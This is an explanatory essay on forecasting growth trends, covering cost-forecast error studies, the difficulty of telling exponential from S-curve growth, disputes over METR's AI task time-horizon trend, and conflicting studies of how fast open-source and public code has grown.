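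In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting unit costs. They used inflation-adjusted cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, over 10 to 39 years each. In Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, proposed in 1936 for aircraft, cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever made. The other formulas used annual production or combined several of these factors. For each technology, the researchers fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, forecast every later year on record, and repeated this for every possible starting year.

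Nagy and colleagues dropped one of the six, which combined time with cumulative production, because it made large and erratic forecast errors despite fitting the past well. The remaining five produced 37,745 errors. They measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between actual and predicted cost, and found that the square root of the error grew by about 0.025 a year from a starting value of 0.16 to 0.19. A typical forecast was therefore off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten and a factor of three after twenty.

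Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, and the differences between technologies were about ten times larger than those between formulas. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production is x = A·e^(gt) and cost is y = B·e^(−mt), eliminating t makes y proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

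Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Their forecast for the first year dropped sharply below the last observed price because they used a fixed trend and recent prices had risen above it.

Farmer and Lafond replaced the fixed trend with a random walk, which gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible year they estimated the drift from the previous five changes alone, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. To compare milk with transistors, they divided each error by K̂, the estimated standard deviation of that technology's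 yearly changes. Their formula for the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The bracket is the random-walk result derived above. The fraction in front accounts for K being an estimate and approaches 1 as the record gets longer. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error in multiples of one year's noise.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 20 past changes |
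|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ equals m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about the rate contributes more to the error than future shocks do, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

Actual forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain this by persistence, meaning that a year of unusually fast change tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter θ for persistence, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. They chose that value to fit the errors, which weakens the match as evidence for their explanation. Estimating θ from the individual series gave an average of only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too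 low to explain the errors. The series are too short to show which value is right.

Forecast errors fell as the record length m rose from 4 to 16, much as they would if each technology's rate stayed constant. If lasting changes in the rate were frequent, old data would have made the forecasts worse. The noise was larger where progress was faster. On the fitted line, a technology whose cost falls 10% a year has yearly noise of about 10%, and one whose cost falls 2% a year has noise of 3.5%.

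The solar panel forecast used 33 yearly price changes, with a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15. Starting from 82 cents per watt in 2013, it gives a median of about 15 cents in 2030, a 95% range of roughly 2 cents to $1.18, and a 5% chance that the price would be higher than in 2013. The forecast uses the median because the mean is unusable at long horizons. Uncertainty about the drift makes the mean eventually rise without limit, even while the median keeps falling.

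Their test makes the forecasts look better than it should, because they used the full record to choose technologies that were improving and so excluded cases such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to exclude. Even so, at horizons beyond 11 years, actual costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

Forecasts for energy technologies erred in the other direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods predicted slower cost reductions than occurred. The review also reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and that every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within their forecast intervals. This was a mild test, because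 four years is only two doublings at Moore's pace.

Most of this evidence concerns falling costs, and growing quantities may be harder to forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, though the fits ranged from very good to rather poor. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggests that production shows systematic departures from an exponential more often than cost does, and they had no tested error formula for production.

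## Telling an exponential from a curve that is about to bend

The error formulas for technology costs allow for bad years and a badly measured rate, but they don't include a ceiling. Every growing physical quantity has a ceiling, and its height is nearly impossible to estimate from noisy data until growth has visibly slowed.

### How little early data reveal

The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has its midpoint at x = 0 and levels off at 1, while the exponential 0.51·e^(0.69x) grows without limit.

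| x | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.128 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.017 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 4.042 |

Up to the midpoint, the curves differ by at most 2% of the ceiling. At x = 3, the exponential is more than four times as high as the other curve.

The two curves are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic axis, because at x = −5 the exponential is 2.4 times the logistic. The exponential's growth rate is 0.69 throughout, while the logistic's falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The kind of noise matters because errors of constant absolute size swamp the small early values, where the curves differ most in percentage terms. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, also note that such errors distort estimates of a changing growth rate more than proportional errors do.

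Proportional errors can still hide a distant ceiling. In the earlier example, a platform has a billion possible users. In the logistic equation, the growth rate falls below its initial value by the fraction x/K, so dividing the year's average number of users by the measured fractional shortfall estimates K. Suppose each yearly count has a random error of 5%. The table shows the estimated ceilings when measured growth is one standard deviation too low or too high.

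| Year | Users at end of year, millions | True shortfall in growth | Estimated ceiling, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74 | 5% | 350 to no ceiling |
| 5 | 139 | 10% | 500 to 66,000 |
| 6 | 243 | 19% | 650 to 2,200 |
| 7 | 391 | 31% | 750 to 1,500 |
| 8 | 563 | 48% | 820 to 1,270 |

After four doublings, the growth figures are consistent with both a ceiling of 350 million and no ceiling. The range of possible ceilings becomes narrow enough to be useful in about year 7, just before the inflection point. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the initial growth rate is known and that the curve is exactly logistic.

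The errors are also lopsided. In year 4, the estimated ceiling is below the true 1 billion about half the time and above it only about 20% of the time. In the remaining 30% or so, chance pushes the measured growth above its initial rate, and the fit gives no ceiling. A forecaster who discards those cases as failed fits will get a ceiling that is too low about 70% of the time.

### The shape of the brake is unknown too

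The logistic curve is only one way to slow down. Sandberg and colleagues write the general case as

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y,

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor, which is 1 when y is small and falls to zero at the ceiling K. In the logistic curve H is 1 − y/K, so it starts falling at once. If H is instead the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/K, the quantity grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half the ceiling and slows only after that.

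With this second kind of brake, the platform would double every year until it had 500 million users. Up to then, even perfectly accurate counts would be the same whether the ceiling was 1 billion or 20 billion. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different parameter values produce the same observations. Fitting a logistic curve makes the ceiling identifiable, but only because the forecaster has assumed a particular brake. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

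In each of two simulated epidemics, a tenth of the population behaves differently from the rest. In the first, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious a day later. In the second, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group is immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases carry almost no information about the large group. Sales of new products can follow the same pattern if enthusiasts buy first and behave differently from later buyers.

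Data that extend to the inflection point do not determine the ceiling either. The same paper shows curves that agree up to that point and then level off at different heights. Doubling the value at the inflection point gives the ceiling only if the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

### Forecasts that bent too soon

S-curves often fit past data very well, but Sandberg and colleagues identify two typical faults in forecasts made with them. The fitted inflection point lands close to the present, and the estimated ceiling is extremely uncertain.

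They demonstrated the first fault by simulating an outbreak person by person and fitting a logistic curve to the total cases at successive dates. The estimated inflection point moved forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, at about time 20, so each earlier forecast put the turn close at hand. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. They advise reading such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the growth rate falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

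Real forecasts have failed in the same direction, by predicting a peak too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, assuming that production rises and falls along a bell-shaped curve. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising. In July 2020 a team published a logistic forecast of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, with the peak in late October. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

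The paper's examples were chosen to make its point, not sampled at random from forecasts, so they do not show how often S-curves fail. The mathematics gives a better reason to expect the problem. An analysis the paper cites found that early observations are sensitive to the growth rate k and almost insensitive to the ceiling, and that this reverses after the inflection point.

In a test by Sandberg and colleagues, knowing the true growth rate reduced the bias in estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling but did not make a typical estimate more accurate. They took five noisy readings from a curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and estimated the ceiling with and without the true growth rate, repeating the procedure 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 without the growth rate and 1.04 with it, which they count as a clear improvement. But the standard deviation of the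 estimates also rose, from 0.14 to 0.19. Combining bias and scatter gives a typical error of about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. They also started by assuming that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, a range centred on the true value.

### What does help

A bend that has already begun leaves a pattern in the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the platform's users for years 0 to 6 has an R-squared of 0.999, yet the counts lie 5% below the line in year 0, up to 5% above it in the middle and 7% below it in year 6. Random errors would show no such pattern. Low, high and then low residuals mean that growth is slowing, and high, low and then high residuals mean that it is speeding up. The line forecasts 3.5 billion users in year 10, while the logistic curve forecasts 837 million.

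Growth rates over successive windows show the same slowdown more directly. The platform grows 99% a year over years 0 to 2, 94% over years 2 to 4, and 81% over years 4 to 6. With 5% errors in the counts, the drop to 94% could easily be chance, but the drop to 81% is less likely to be.

Because a logistic curve has one more parameter than an exponential, it will nearly always fit past data at least slightly better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charge for the extra parameter. When the errors are independent and follow a bell curve,

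AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k here is the number of parameters. BIC replaces 2k with k·ln n, and for both the lower score wins. With 15 observations, a ceiling earns its place if it cuts the squared error by at least 12% under AIC, or 17% under BIC. Neither score can detect a brake that has not yet begun to act, and both mislead if the errors in neighbouring years are related.

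Hold-out tests can also miss the bend. An exponential fitted to the platform's first five counts overshoots by 7% in year 5 and 20% in year 6, so a test on those years would reveal the bend. A test on years 3 and 4 would miss it because the curves had hardly separated by then.

Knowledge from outside the series can help much more. If the ceiling K is known, the forecaster can plot the logarithm of x/(K − x). In logistic growth this plot is a straight line from the beginning, so the forecaster can use even early data to test the model and estimate when the inflection point will come. For a product that every household will eventually own, K is the number of households. For an epidemic, the population sets an upper limit, and R0, the average number of people each patient infects at the start, narrows it further. In the simplest model, active infections stop rising once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of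 the population has caught the disease, which is half if R0 is 2 and two thirds if it is 3. New infections continue after that point, and about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease if R0 is 2. But early estimates of R0 are uncertain, and people change their behaviour when they hear a frightening forecast.

Some forecasters conclude that a plain exponential is safer for near-term forecasts, while others object that a model with no upper limit is bound to mislead. The platform example gives some support to both views. Suppose that in year 4 one forecaster extends the doubling, and another uses a model with a low but plausible ceiling of 350 million.

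| Year | Actual users, millions | Exponential | Logistic with ceiling of 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 139 | 149 | 123 |
| 6 | 243 | 298 | 182 |
| 8 | 563 | 1,191 | 284 |
| 10 | 837 | 4,763 | 331 |

The exponential forecast is slightly closer for two years. By year 8 both forecasts are off by a factor of about two. By year 10 the exponential is nearly six times too high, while the forecast with the wrong ceiling is 2.5 times too low. It seems best to use the exponential for the next doubling or two, and a range of justified ceilings for anything longer.

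### The length of software tasks that AI systems complete

A current dispute about AI turns on the same question. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit, which tests AI systems, rates them by the difficulty of the software tasks they can do. METR hires skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. On a task that takes people t minutes, the system's chance of success is

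p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because it had seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. That instability is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but a ceiling is still possible, since a logistic curve with a very high one would fit as well as the exponential.

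*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a plateau is just as plausible. The paper, published in February 2026, fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted curve must level off at no more than about five hours. An inflection point this close to the end of the data is the typical fault that Sandberg and colleagues describe.

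The logistic curve has a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. With 15 observations, the gap gives the logistic an AIC advantage of about 36 after the penalty for its extra parameter, which would normally be decisive. However, they fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so measuring error in minutes favours the logistic. An error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about five minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the best horizon in late 2022 would have been only about four minutes, so errors in the first several doublings barely affect the score.

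Their main model multiplies a system's basic ability by a factor for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another advance on the scale of reasoning arrives. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether one will. They present the model as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal, and note that they had too little data to test it on points they hadn't used to fit it.

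They also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In between, each part that saturates stops contributing to growth, so the doubling time should lengthen. But recorded doubling times shortened, from about 210 days historically to about 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The two-part model can fit this because its reasoning factor takes effect only in the later systems, but the simple theorem cannot.

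New measurements soon contradicted the single logistic curve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is above the fitted ceiling. The scales differ somewhat because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in January, which METR (2026) called a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The interval does not rule out the old exponential, however, since doubling every seven months from five hours would have given about 6.4 hours.

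The forecast with two S-curves matched the exponential until July, so only later data could prove it wrong. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, mainly on tasks whose success a computer can check. The plateau had not arrived more than four months after the date the model predicted for it. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months, which is closer to the recent pace than the seven months METR first reported.

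In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks included too few long ones. According to Cotra, METR also had to guess the human completion time for many of the long tasks instead of measuring it. If the trend had begun to bend that spring, the change would have been very hard to detect in the data. The November update added much longer tasks, and its full title says that the abilities "are getting harder to measure".

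The shape of the trend also depends on measuring tasks by the time they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time made little difference to how hard the AI systems found a task. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose with human time roughly as METR assumes. Fithian's estimates predicted success better on data left out of the fit. A fast rise from 2 to 30 minutes is thus weak evidence of accelerating ability, while doublings beyond 30 minutes are more comparable with one another.

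Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the line on a logarithmic axis. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data.

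Work outside the test may not follow the same curve. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap fits METR's caution that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The slower growth is a better reason for doubt than the gap, but four months is only about one doubling at the recent pace, which is too short to establish a different growth rate.

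## Growth in the amount of software

METR's series covers only seven years, but records of code go back much further. Programmers keep their work in version control systems, which store every saved change, or commit, with its date. Researchers can use a project's commits to work out how many lines it gained in any month. Several groups have done this for thousands or millions of projects with public code, and they disagree about whether the total amount of code has grown exponentially.

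### A doubling time of 14 months

Deshpande and Riehle (2008) made an influential claim about open-source software, whose licences let anyone use, change and share the code. For *The Total Growth of Open Source*, they took 5,122 popular, active projects from Ohloh, a website that tracked such projects, and added up the lines contributed each month from 1995 to 2006, leaving out blank lines and comments (notes for human readers). Because programmers often paste existing code into a project, Deshpande and Riehle made one count with every commit and another without commits of more than 3,060 lines, which they treated as likely copies.

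An exponential gave the best fit to every series.

| Series | Growth per month (continuous) | Doubling time, months | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added each month | 4.64% | 14.9 | 0.90 |
| Total lines, all commits | 5.55% | 12.5 | 0.96 |
| Total lines, without very large commits | 4.64% | 14.9 | 0.96 |
| New projects each month | 3.5% | 19.8 | 0.88 |
| Total projects | 4.99% | 13.9 | 0.96 |

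They concluded that the amount of open-source code and the number of projects both doubled about every 14 months. They had also found that the number of commits per week grew exponentially while the average commit stayed about the same size, which supports the result for the growth in code.

The high R-squared values are weak evidence for the model, since almost any rising series gives one. Comparing the formulas with the data for the last month is a better test. For total lines with all commits, the formula is 784,098·e^(0.0555x), where x is the number of months since January 1995. At x = 144, the end of 2006, it gives about 2.3 billion lines, but the paper's chart of the total stops at 1.2 billion. The formula for total projects gives about 9,400 at the same date, but the sample had only 5,122.

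The formula for lines added each month does much better. Summed over the 144 months, it gives about 1.2 billion lines, which agrees with the chart. So the monthly additions probably did grow roughly exponentially, while the total did not. A total that starts small has a higher growth rate than the monthly additions at first, then slows towards their rate. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the total averages the fast early growth with the slower later growth, so it ends too high. *Addendum to Total Growth of Open Source Paper*, by Riehle, later showed the same data on a logarithmic axis. A reader commented on the page, in German, that the data scatter widely and follow a curve instead of a straight line.

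The choice of projects probably exaggerated the growth as well. Deshpande and Riehle picked projects that were popular in 2007, and they mention that many programs from a large 1998 software collection had since become too obscure to be in the sample. The sample therefore omits code written in the 1990s for projects that later faded, which makes the early totals too small and the rise from them too steep. It also omits projects too young to be popular by 2007, which has the opposite effect, but the paper gives no way to measure either effect.

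If the total had kept doubling every 14 months, it would have doubled twelve times in the 168 months from the end of 2006 to the end of 2020. The 5,122 projects would have grown by a factor of 4,096, from 1.2 billion lines to nearly 5 trillion. Deshpande and Riehle did not make that forecast. They asked how long the growth could last and remarked that different periods might turn out to follow different curves.

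### A peak in 2013

A replication found that they do. For *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2022) collected monthly records from 1991 to 2020 for 172,833 projects on the same website, by then renamed Open Hub.

| Measure per month | Roughly exponential until | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added, with comments | 2009 | 184 million, April 2013 | back to the 2005 level by the end of 2020 |
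| Commits | 2009 | over 600,000, March 2013 | about the level of late 2005 by 2020 |
| Contributors | 2009 | 107,915, March 2013 | back to the 2008 level by 2018 |
| New projects | 2010 | none given | sharp drop in 2011, lasting decline from 2013 |

The early part of the record confirms the exponential growth that Deshpande and Riehle found, but the later part shows that it did not continue. Programmers added 34.5 billion lines to these projects in thirty years. If the 14-month doubling had continued, the much smaller 2008 sample would have reached about 140 times as many lines.

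Dorner and colleagues describe the growth of open source as "exhausted", but their figures measure how much code was added each month, not the total. The total was still rising in 2020, when programmers were adding about as many lines a month as in 2005. Its growth had slowed, both in lines per month and in percentage terms. Dorner and colleagues suggest several reasons why contributions might really have fallen, including fewer volunteers, code that has become too complex for newcomers, and a shortage of functions left to write, but they could not test any of these with their data.

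### An archive that kept growing

Another large study, *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019), covers many of the same years and reaches the opposite result. It uses a February 2018 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive started by the French research institute Inria that tries to collect all public source code, whatever its licence or quality. The copy contains 943 million different commits and 3.98 billion different files. Rousseau and colleagues sorted the commits by date and counted each file only in the month when it first appeared anywhere.

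For almost twenty years from 1999, the counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. New commits follow 60·e^(0.27(t − 1970)), where t is the year, so they grow 31% a year and double about every 30 months. New files follow 2.5·e^(0.37(t − 1970)), so they grow 45% a year and double about every 22 months. The number of new files per commit therefore doubled about every seven years. Rousseau and colleagues could not say whether better tools or different working habits caused this. The growth rate of software depends on whether one counts commits or files. Over ten years at these rates, commits would increase 15-fold and files 40-fold.

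Between 2013 and 2018, the archive's new commits nearly quadrupled while Open Hub's fell. Three differences between the studies could explain this conflict.

The two sources include different projects. Open Hub lists collaborative projects with an open-source licence. The archive also includes personal websites, example code and collaborative writing, as long as they are public. The archive had about eight times as many commits in 2018 as Open Hub had recorded by 2020. Both trends could be correct if most of the new activity after 2009 took place in small personal projects.

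Open Hub may also have missed a growing share of the projects that met its own criteria. Someone has to add a project to the site or its crawlers have to find it, and a project from 2018 had less time for that than one from 2008. If the true number of new projects doubled every 30 months while the share that Open Hub picked up halved every 24 months, its count of new projects would fall by about 7% a year. Dorner and colleagues suspect that Open Hub missed projects in this way, because they could find no other reason for the sudden drop in new projects in 2011. Open Hub had no activity data for about half of the 355,111 projects it listed. They checked its counts by hand for five projects and found no significant errors, but this check could not detect projects missing from the site.

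**Duplicates.** Programmers copy whole projects to work on them separately, and a simple sum counts the same code again each time. Rousseau and colleagues cite a study of over 4 million GitHub projects in which almost 70% of the code consisted of exact copies of other files. Dorner and colleagues excluded 621 projects that Open Hub had marked as duplicates, 72 of them copies of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Dorner and colleagues suggest that duplication helps to explain the archive's faster growth, but this is not convincing, because the archive stores each identical file and commit only once and the growth rates refer to these unique items. The archive does count near-copies as new, such as a file with one changed character or a commit that someone repeats in another project with a new date. Neither study measured how much these near-copies add.

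**The largest projects.** Dorner and colleagues removed monthly values more than three standard deviations from the average. They had a good reason, because in November 2018 one contributor to a project called Beagle Board made 453,380 commits by splitting a single large change into tiny pieces. But the rule also removed any month in which a project had more than 708 commits, 26 contributors or 553,097 new lines, which excluded Linux and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many computers. The rule removed a quarter of the commits and over a third of the lines.

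Excluding projects above a fixed level of activity can make growth look like decline. If the cutoff is between 700 and 800 commits a month, a project that makes 600 a month in one year, 700 in the next and 800 in the third adds 600, then 700, then nothing to the total. As more projects pass the cutoff, the total leaves out more commits from later years than from earlier ones.

This effect is too small to explain the whole conflict. Dorner and colleagues removed 29 million commits. Even if all of them dated from 2014 to 2020, they would add only about 350,000 commits a month to a series that had peaked at just over 600,000. Doubling every 30 months from the peak would have produced about 5 million a month by the end of 2020. Restoring the large projects might reduce or even cancel the decline, but it could not bring back exponential growth.

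The missing projects are therefore the most likely explanation. A third source also suggests that public programming did not shrink. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts activity in public projects on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. According to WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), this count rose from about 1.7 billion in 2019 to 2.1 billion in 2020, while Open Hub's numbers were near their lowest in fifteen years.

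Nobody has measured whether collaborative open-source projects, as opposed to everything people make public, kept growing after 2013. Dorner and colleagues assume that the archive contains all of open source but do not know what share it actually contains. Applying Open Hub's criteria to the archive's data would answer the question.

The archive has also grown more slowly than its fitted trend. Five more years at the fitted rates would have given about 3.7 billion commits and 25 billion files. Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2023), in *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem*, report more than 2 billion commits and between 12 and 14 billion files as of February 2023, so both forecasts were nearly twice too high. Growth in public code may have slowed, or the archive's crawlers may have fallen behind. The 2018 data already showed a false drop in the most recent months because the crawlers had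 not yet visited every project, and the latest part of any such archive tends to show a similar drop.

### Individual programs

The total amount of software can grow exponentially even though individual programs do not. Deshpande and Riehle reviewed earlier studies of single projects, most of which found linear or quadratic growth. GCC and Apache grew linearly. In a study of 4,047 projects, Koch found that a quadratic curve fitted better than a straight line. If a project's size is proportional to the square of its age t, its proportional growth rate is 2/t, so a ten-year-old project grows about 20% a year and a twenty-year-old one about 10%.

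Deshpande and Riehle reasoned that the total could still be exponential if the number of projects was. To see why, suppose new projects start at a rate B·e^(rt) and each has s(a) lines when it reaches age a. The total is then the sum over all ages,

∫ B·e^(r(t − a))·s(a) da = B·e^(rt) · ∫ e^(−ra)·s(a) da.

Once the process has run long enough, the integral on the right is constant and the total grows at the rate r. The size curve s(a) affects how much code there is but not how fast the total grows. In their data, however, lines added doubled every 15 months and new projects every 20. The arrival of new projects therefore can't fully explain the growth unless twelve years was too short for the process to settle, which is quite possible.

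Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016) conducted the largest study of individual systems, *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*. It covers 404 million lines of code, 358 million of them from 1,218 open-source projects and the rest from nine commercial products. The median compound annual growth rate across the systems was 21%, with a margin of one percentage point. They describe this as a doubling about every 42 months.

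The systems grew so irregularly that Hatton and colleagues thought only a single number made sense, so they used the end-point method. Programmers often reorganise a program and delete large parts of it, so its size drops before rising again. The 21% therefore describes how much a typical system had grown by the end, and doesn't show that it grew exponentially along the way. It may also be too high for software in general, because the study included only systems with at least 50,000 lines, and a program that never grew much is unlikely to reach that size.

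They also collected published figures for other systems, for which the median was 16%.

| System | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| BIND, which looks up internet addresses | 2000–2009 | 7% |
| Airbus A380 software | 2004–2008 | 11% |
| Software in US military aircraft | 1960–2013 | 18% |
| NASA's Mars missions | 1982–2010 | 23% |
| Linux kernel | 1994–2008 | 32% |
| Linux kernel | 1994–1999 | 65% |

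The aircraft and Mars rows compare successive machines rather than versions of one program. The F-4A fighter of 1960 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.7 million.

Software has grown more slowly than Moore's law. Hatton and colleagues point out that if a 1,000-line program from 1965 had doubled every 24 months, it would have had about 20 billion lines by the time they wrote, far more than any program in existence. Doubling every 42 months would have brought it to about 15 million lines, an ordinary size for a large system.

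The Linux kernel is the most studied single program. Godfrey and Tu found that it grew "super-linearly" in the 1990s, and Robles and colleagues later confirmed this. The term is easy to misread, because it means only faster than a straight line, which includes quadratic growth. In Hatton and colleagues' table, the kernel grew from 0.17 million lines in 1994 to 2.1 million in 1999, and another study counted 4.9 million in 2008. The two studies counted lines somewhat differently, since the second starts from 0.1 million in 1994, but together they imply that growth slowed from 65% a year between 1994 and 1999 to only about 10% a year between 1999 and 2008. The proportional growth rate would also fall on a polynomial curve. An exponential fitted in 1999 and extended to 2008 would have predicted nearly 200 million lines.

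### What GitHub's numbers count

The most recent figures on code come from GitHub, and their sharp rise in 2026 has drawn wide attention. To compare them, it helps to know that a push is an upload of one or more commits, and a pull request is a proposal that a project accept a set of changes.

GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2025), put the number of commits in 2025 at 986 million. The figure is a count of pushes, since a table in the same report gives an average of 82.19 million pushes a month, which comes to 986 million over twelve months. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses both words for the same number. The count appears to cover only public projects, which is the report's default, and the report says that it filters out bots where it can identify them. Its "2025" runs from September 2024 to August 2025. Most activity on the site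 is private, as public projects received only 18.5% of all contributions in that year.

WIPO's figure for 2025 is close to 5 billion, about five times as high. It too covers only public projects and leaves out automated activity that produces nothing useful, so the two figures must measure different things. WIPO adds up the "commit pushes" that each country's projects send and receive, so one push may count twice, but halving the total still leaves 2.5 billion. The remaining gap would close if WIPO counts the commits inside each push and an average push contains about two and a half of them. That average is plausible. GitHub's *Still Committing Like Crazy* describes a week, when the site was far smaller, in which programmers sent about 3.5 commits per push, and the average in the year to September 2026 was 1.9.

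A count with an unclear unit can still give a usable growth rate if its definition stays the same. WIPO's series grew by an average of close to 19% a year from 2019 to 2025, and GitHub's count of pushes grew by 25% in the last year of its data.

The 14-fold growth in GitHub commits reported in 2026 appears to come from comparing two different kinds of count. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that the site was now receiving 275 million a week, which put it on pace for 14 billion in 2026 even without further growth. Willison (2026) quoted the post, and Daring Fireball covered it under the headline *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026). But the 1 billion was the number of public pushes, while the 275 million appears to be the number of commits of all kinds.

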